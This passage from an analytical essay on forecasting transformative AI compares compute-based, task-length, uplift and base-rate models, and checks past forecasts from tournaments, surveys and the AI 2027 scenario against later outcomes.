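Hadshar reports that the 2020 model gave a probability of about 8% that enough computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra expected the difference between affordable computation and transformative AI to matter most at the two ends of the curve. In the first few years, a lack of data or the time needed for testing could hold AI back even if computation were cheap. Late in the century, someone might well have found a completely different route to transformative AI. She treated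 the output as a rough forecast of transformative AI only for dates 10 to 50 years ahead. By 2022 she had moved her own median from 2050 to 2040, partly because she had somewhat lowered her bar for what counts as transformative.

### The same models with superforecasters' numbers

The 2022 tournament included questions on spending, computing prices and algorithmic efficiency, so the Forecasting Research Institute could put participants' answers into Cotra's model in place of some of her inputs. It did the same with the Direct Approach, a 2023 model from the research group Epoch. That model estimates how much computation transformative AI would need based on how AI systems have improved with more training, without reference to brains. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the results.

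| Model and source of inputs | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, Cotra's 2020 inputs | 46% | Not given | 78% | About 2050 |
| Biological anchors, some superforecaster inputs | 20% | 35% | 61% | About 2080 |
| Direct Approach, Epoch's default inputs | 70% | 76% | 80% | 2036 |
| Direct Approach, some superforecaster inputs | 38% | 53% | 66% | 2065 |
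| Direct Approach, some expert inputs | 49% | 65% | 74% | 2052 |

Different growth rates account for most of the difference between Epoch's dates and the superforecasters'. Epoch extended past trends and projected that spending on the largest training run would rise by 34% to 91% a year, while superforecasters expected 6% to 11%. Epoch also projected that algorithms would improve by 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, while superforecasters expected 0.09 to 0.2.

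As a rough calculation, if we take the middle of each range and assume that chips add another 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, effective computation grows by about 0.75 orders of magnitude a year on Epoch's inputs and 0.3 on the superforecasters'. If today's largest training run is too small by a factor of a billion, the gap closes in 12 years on Epoch's inputs and 30 on the superforecasters'. Epoch put the cost of the largest run at $60 million and the superforecasters put it at $35 million, but using Epoch's figure would bring the superforecasters' date forward by only about nine months.

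When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median of 3.8% for transformative AI by 2070, far below the 35% and 53% in the table. These figures describe different events, so the superforecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves. Cotra's model estimates when developers could afford to train software with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. The 3.8% was for reaching the 115% growth threshold, which also requires companies to build the software and the economy to respond very quickly. When the same survey asked about AGI, the superforecasters' median was 13%, so the choice of event explains part of the gap.

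The rest may come from the parts of the model that the superforecasters never supplied. The Institute kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation transformative AI needs, and the tournament had no question about that. Someone who expects cheap computation but doubts that computation is what AI lacks could give the inputs in the table and still reject the output. If the median superforecaster had accepted the 35%, she would have arrived at 3.8% by giving explosive growth by 2070 an 11% chance, assuming affordable computation. Hadshar thinks the forecasters would very likely not have accepted the Direct Approach's assumptions either. The two models use largely the same forecasters' numbers but differ by 18 percentage points for 2070, which gives some idea of how much the retained assumptions matter.

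So the exercise shows which of the superforecasters' beliefs pushed the date back, but it can't show that they actually expected transformative AI around 2080. Those beliefs are much easier to check than a forecast for 2070. For example, their forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million was probably too low when they submitted it in October 2022, since Epoch later estimated that GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million to train.

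### Extending a trend in task length

More recent forecasts start from what AI systems can do. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. If that length keeps doubling at a steady rate,

months needed = doubling time in months × log₂(target length ÷ current length).

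A 2,000-hour task, about a year of full-time work, is 250 times as long as an 8-hour task, a difference of about eight doublings. Eight doublings take 32 months at four months each, or 56 months at seven months each, METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. If AI could do 8-hour tasks at the end of 2026, it would be able to do 2,000-hour tasks in August 2029 on the faster trend and August 2031 on the slower one.

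The trend may not hold. If the first doubling took four months, eight doublings would take 46 months if each took 10% longer than the one before, but 23 months if each took 10% less time. In theuninterrupted faster case, the calculation would reach tasks of *any* length within 40 months. The curves look alike at first, so it is hard to tell from past data which one is right. The AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable numbers, and changing only the one that controls whether doublings speed up could move one milestone from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR's alternative has eight, so it is easier to see what drives its answer, though the answer is not necessarily more accurate.

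The current task length is also open to dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the benchmark trend with records of how staff at two AI companies use their models. On real work, the task length at 80% success was about nine minutes at Google. At OpenAI it was 16 minutes after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, while extrapolating from benchmarks would give a figure 33 times higher. Starting from 16 minutes, AI needs about 13 doublings to reach 2,000 hours, which would take more than four years at four months per doubling. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, which would make a four-month doubling time too short as well.

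But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take people years or even decades, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. The estimates of sixteen minutes and several years could both be accurate, for different tasks. Anyone extending the trend has to decide which tasks resemble the job that AI must eventually do.

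### The AI Futures Project's target and inputs

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses such trends to forecast dates, which it revises every few months. Its first milestone is an automated coder, which AI reaches when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This milestone is much narrower than AGI, let alone transformative AI, but the group cares about it because AI that writes software could speed up the research that produces better AI.

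In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. That half-month difference adds up to only four months over eight doublings, so most of the two-year gap between their medians must come from other inputs or from their own adjustments.

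Kokotajlo also changed the endpoint. He had thought that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. He reduced this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, but he had no measurement to support that specific number. In the simple extrapolation, this change alone removes about one and a half doublings, or six months at the new rate.

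By August the AI Futures Project had concluded that task length was a poor guide to the endpoint, and that perhaps no finite length would correspond to an automated coder. It therefore added two more inputs, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the project extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

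The calculation's weak point is its estimate of today's uplift. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 in an internal survey in April, but people easily overestimate how much a tool helps them. An earlier METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

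In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding. A reader commenting under the AI Futures Project's August update quoted Kokotajlo's result from the version that relies on uplift, which gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by November 2026, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by May 2031. Other commenters doubted the inputs. One asked how anyone could use a speed-up to predict when a company would dismiss its programmers, since AI can multiply the output of people it cannot replace. Two thought revenue was an unreliable proxy for capability, because companies can sell more AI without making it much more capable.

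All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same people chose the numbers for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The methods also share a model of how quickly computation and research will grow, so an error in that model would affect every date.

The authors also adjust the model's results using their own judgment. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes nobody has found and for shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow it down.

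### The November 2026 revision

Three months later the forecasts changed sharply. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi.

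In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

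In one method, Lifland and colleagues ran the old model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those futures is February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because the acceleration had then been more gradual. This is a standard way to update a model, but it keeps the structure under which the observation had looked very unlikely. If that structure is wrong, the futures they kept may be no better a guide than the ones they discarded. They looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. They also relied on simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

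Almost everything depends on how far one trusts METR's estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, and that METR's access depends on the company's cooperation. Cotra, who now works at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but called for far more and better evidence. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution is smaller than 1.7, and the argument for a runaway process in 2027 is weaker. Even Zvi, who thinks people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under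 50% in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

### Starting from a base rate

A forecaster can also ignore what AI can do and consider only how long people have been trying to build AGI. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, developed this approach in 2021 under the name "semi-informative priors". In its simplest form, each year since the field began in 1956 counts as one attempt. The forecaster chooses a probability of success for the first attempt, 1/*m*, and lowers it with each failure. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is

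*k* ÷ (*m* − 1 + *n* + *k*).

Davidson preferred to start from a probability of about 1 in 300 that the first attempt at AGI would succeed. By 2020 there had been 64 failed attempts, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%. Starting from 1 in 100 gives 9%, and starting from 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%.

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort, though, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson also measured attempts by growth in the number of researchers and in computation, which raised the probability. His overall central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. These are best used as starting points, so a forecaster who gives 50% by 2036 should be able to name the evidence for raising the estimate from 8%.

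### The judgements inside the calculation

| Method | What data can inform | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Spending, computing prices, algorithmic efficiency | How much computation is enough |
| Task length | Past doubling times | Which tasks matter, the future shape of the trend and the length required |
| Coding uplift | Experiments and staff surveys | The true speed-up today and the speed-up that implies an automated coder |
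| Revenue | Company accounts | How much revenue an automated coder would bring in |
| Semi-informative priors | Years, researchers and computation so far | The chance of success at the first attempt, and what counts as an attempt |

A critic can change one number in a model and see how far the date moves, which is not possible with a set of votes. She may find that an apparently important disagreement, such as one over the cost of the largest training run, hardly affects the date. A model can also prove badly wrong within months, which an answer of "uncertain" cannot. Kokotajlo's model, for example, assigned a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up that METR's report implies.

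The right-hand column of the table is still expert opinion, often from two or three people rather than a panel. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI models by challenging their main assumptions, varying their inputs and comparing their predictions with what happens. A panel could help to challenge the assumptions and vary the inputs. If forty-five experts were asked what task length an automated coder requires, they would probably disagree widely, and the spread of their answers would be a better input than one person's estimate that changed from three years to one.

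None of the AI Futures Project's milestones is a growth rate, either. To forecast transformative AI from the arrival of an automated coder, a forecaster has to judge how quickly better software leads to better AI in general, and how quickly firms, laboratories and factories put that AI to use. An economist who expects firms to adopt AI slowly could agree that the automated coder will arrive in mid-2028 and still answer "uncertain" to the Clark Center's statement about growth.

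## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet say who was right about transformative AI. But the same groups have also forecast test scores, contest results and company revenues, and many of those forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with participants' final forecasts. The biggest surprises include four AI results. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's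 best school-age mathematicians.

| What AI achieved | Probability superforecasters had given it | Probability experts in the field had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events that a good forecaster gives a 2.3% chance will occasionally happen, so the Olympiad result alone proves little. It is more telling that both groups underestimated AI all four times, and that superforecasters underestimated it by more than the other group each time.

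Even so, the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, because the questions also covered subjects other than AI, such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

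The Institute also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, but they did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. But the no-change rule would have missed the entire rise in scores on MATH.

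Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant to roughly the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels out individual mistakes, but it can't correct for a whole group underestimating how fast AI will improve.

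### Other forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasters had made the same mistake a year earlier. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best MATH score by June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they predicted 12.7% and that many of them called anything above 20% extremely unlikely. A Google model scored about 50%.

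Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much better. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th, both reasonably close to the middle. Sarma and colleagues report that he and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated in his contests. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Sarma and colleagues report that the superforecasters missed by the most, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the experts did.

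Forecasts for 2025 no longer all erred in the same direction. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, which recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
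|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
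| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

The respondents underestimated revenue even though half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, which makes them far more optimistic about AI progress than most researchers. Part of the error came from the question, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, when revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

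Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and the company did. Some had doubted that OpenAI would want to report a high rating, so their forecasts depended partly on how they judged its incentives.

### The expert panel's forecasts so far

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is younger, and few of its forecasts can be checked yet. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult competitive programming problems, the panel's median forecast was 14%, and AI has since scored 33%. Some members expected faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. The Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on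 such questions and see what they believe about other topics.

In its spring 2026 wave, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. The actual length reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

The experts' median will be exactly right only if task length grows by 10% in nearly eight months, a rate at which it would double about every five years. If task length doubled every seven months, it would reach nearly 7 hours by the end of the year, and if it doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours. The forecast is therefore probably too low, but the outcome isn't known yet. Panelists who answered in April couldn't have known the May figure. The outcome also depends on what METR manages to measure, and long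 tasks are becoming harder to measure as AI improves.

### The AI Impacts milestones

AI Impacts has asked researchers about dozens of narrower tasks since 2016, so some of its forecasts are old enough to check. Patrick Levermore graded the first survey's forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). As a group, the researchers had the overall speed about right. By his count, they had expected about nine milestones by early 2023, and ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Moving their dates later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and moving them earlier by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29.

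Their forecasts for some individual tasks were much less accurate. In 2016 they gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, by about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the top human score was 90. They also thought a robot would probably fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022. That year a team led from Berkeley announced a robot speed record for folding laundry, but its machine still needed up to two minutes per garment.

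Nobody appointed a judge for these milestones in 2016, so Levermore decided himself what counted as meeting them. Another grader could score the same forecasts somewhat differently.

### AI 2027 against the calendar

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development during 2027. It contains enough numbers for its authors to compare it with events. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a pace of 1 means that a measure is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. Overall, the authors put the pace at about 0.65. The scenario's first 21 months, up to the start of 2027, would then take

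21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months,

which ends in December 2027.

The errors here also went in both directions. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as in the scenario. But its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The authors had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they now think the lead is at most two months.

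The overall pace depends on several choices. Averaging by category gives 0.58 to 0.66, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The authors prefer categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. For task length, they report a pace of 1.04 against their model's prediction and 0.66 against their published graph, which contained an error.

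The score for AI software R&D uplift (how much AI speeds up AI companies' software research as a whole, not just the coding) was only 17%, but it is harder to interpret. According to a reply to criticism on the blog Second Thoughts, the score is low mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of where uplift started. Suppose a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.3 and predicts it will be 1.5 in a year. Later she decides that it was really 1.1 at the start and is 1.33 now. Measured from her old starting point, uplift has made only 15% of the predicted gain, although by her new estimates it has risen by 0.23, more than the 0.2 she predicted.

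The authors also judged that most of the events in the scenario were on pace. They admitted that one passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it.

In August the group graded the scenario again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 0.7 to 0.9. Some of that improvement may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions, including the slow one for SWE-bench. The group also found new misses. The scenario had predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened, and leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security. The largest numerical error was in the prediction of how much the public worries about AI.

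Three months later, progress on one measure seemed to be ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's disputed estimate of progress inside Anthropic is right, AI is already speeding up its own development by the amount that the scenario had predicted for five months later.

### A changed forecast and a wrong one

When *AI 2027* came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He considered 2027 the single most likely year. The AI Futures Project then postponed its dates during 2025, and his median for an automated coder reached late 2029 before the group brought it forward to mid-2028 in April 2026. None of those dates had arrived by then, so despite the revisions, none of the forecasts had yet proved right or wrong.

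A forecaster's median can move even when she learns nothing except that time has passed without AGI. Suppose she gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2070. If 2030 ends without AGI, 90% of her original probability remains, and her new median is the year by which half of that has accumulated. This is the year her original curve reaches 10% + 45% = 55%. If the curve rises steadily between 2045 and 2070, that year is 2050, five years later than her original median, even though she made no mistake.

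New evidence also changes good forecasts. Suppose she gives AGI by 2045 a 50% chance and expects a report next year to raise this to 70% or lower it to 40%. For her beliefs to be consistent, the average of her possible later forecasts must equal her present one:

⅓ × 70% + ⅔ × 40% = 50%.

So she must think the report is twice as likely to lower her forecast as to raise it. If it does raise her forecast, her 50% may still have been sensible given what she knew.

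A forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her own revisions. Yet AI Impacts' median date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round since the first, and Metaculus's date for AGI is now decades earlier than it was in 2020. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that people were adjusting too slowly. It isn't proof, because a few real surprises in a row would produce the same pattern, and AI Impacts surveys different people each time.

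Part of a forecast can prove wrong long before the date it predicts. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's check of the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model. He found that her figures for spending and the price of computation were close, but she had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, and he puts the true rate at 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives about a 4-fold improvement and the second a 243-fold improvement. Her estimate came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task, on which progress was slower than at the frontier of AI. Her forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 can't be checked yet, but anyone using the model now has good reason to change its rate of algorithmic improvement.

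### Does short-range accuracy carry over to decades?

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The most accurate participants were about as divided as everyone else, so in this tournament, knowing who was right about 2025 doesn't help in choosing whose forecasts for 2060 to adopt.

Those data show no sign of a strong relationship, but a real one could still exist, because a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck. If luck accounts for half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 will show up as only about 0.28.

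There are even fewer questions about AI, and they overlap. The experts gave the four AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7, which multiply to about 65. If the results were independent, someone who initially trusted both groups equally would now put the odds at about 65 to 1 that the experts had the better view of AI progress. But the same advances in language models raised all four results. If they count as a single surprise, the odds are between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which is a reason to lean towards the experts but not to ignore the superforecasters.

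People can also agree about the near future but disagree about what it means. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think can be learned from benchmark scores about progress towards HLMI. If both predict 40% on FrontierMath and AI scores 40.7%, the result wouldn't help us decide which of them to believe.

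Benchmark tasks are also much tidier than the work that would transform an economy. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A forecaster could predict the RE-Bench score perfectly and still be wrong about when AI will run a laboratory, let alone when hospitals and factories will reorganise around it.

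Results from ordinary forecasting platforms are inconclusive. The blogger niplav analysed forecasts on Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook. Predictions made long before a question closed were generally less accurate than later ones. Yet forecasts were generally more accurate on questions that took longer to settle, perhaps because people ask easier questions about the distant future. The two sites also gave partly conflicting results. Extrapolating from questions like these to AGI in 2060 would be a guess.

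More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which will at least show whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight. One is the Bostrom question, on which superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance and AI specialists gave it 9%. If Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Both groups think he probably won't, and in that case we would learn very little from the result.

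The record so far is a good reason to distrust superforecasters' low probabilities for advances in AI capabilities, especially on tasks with easily checked answers. It is a much weaker reason to distrust their low probabilities of explosive economic growth, because none of the AI questions they got wrong was about the economy.

### Why agreement panels have no comparable record

The Clark Center's votes on AI and growth can't be graded yet because the earliest period they cover ends around 2035. Even then, an official growth figure won't be enough to judge the statement, which doesn't define "substantial" or specify a baseline, and which attributes the increase to AI. If growth rises by 0.6 percentage points in a decade that also brings cheap energy and higher immigration, economists could still disagree about whether the statement was true.

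To make such a vote gradable, the Center would have to record a few things when the economists vote:

- the measure of income, who publishes it and which release counts,
- the baseline period and the size of increase that counts as substantial,
- whether AI has to be the cause and, if so, who decides, and
- the lowest probability at which each panelist ticks "agree".

The statement might become "US real GDP per person will grow at least 0.5 percentage points a year faster in 2026–2035 than it did in 2015–2024, according to the first official estimates for 2035". This version drops the claim about AI, so it is less interesting but much easier to settle. The Center could also keep its original wording and ask panelists separately how much of any increase they would credit to AI.

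If surveys recorded how likely each expert must consider a statement before agreeing with it, there would be a simple way to test their judgments without asking for a probability each time. If an economist says she agrees only with statements she considers at least 50% likely, then at least half of the statements she agrees with should come true in the long run. If only two out of ten did, she would have been either unlucky or overconfident. If the statements were independent and each really was at least 50% likely, the chance of two or fewer coming true would be at most 5.5%.

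Ten-year forecasts resolve too slowly to give economists a long track record, so the panel would also need to vote on statements that can be checked within a year or two, such as predictions about productivity growth or the share of firms using AI. Those votes would show which panelists use "agree" carefully, but as with superforecasters, a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2035.
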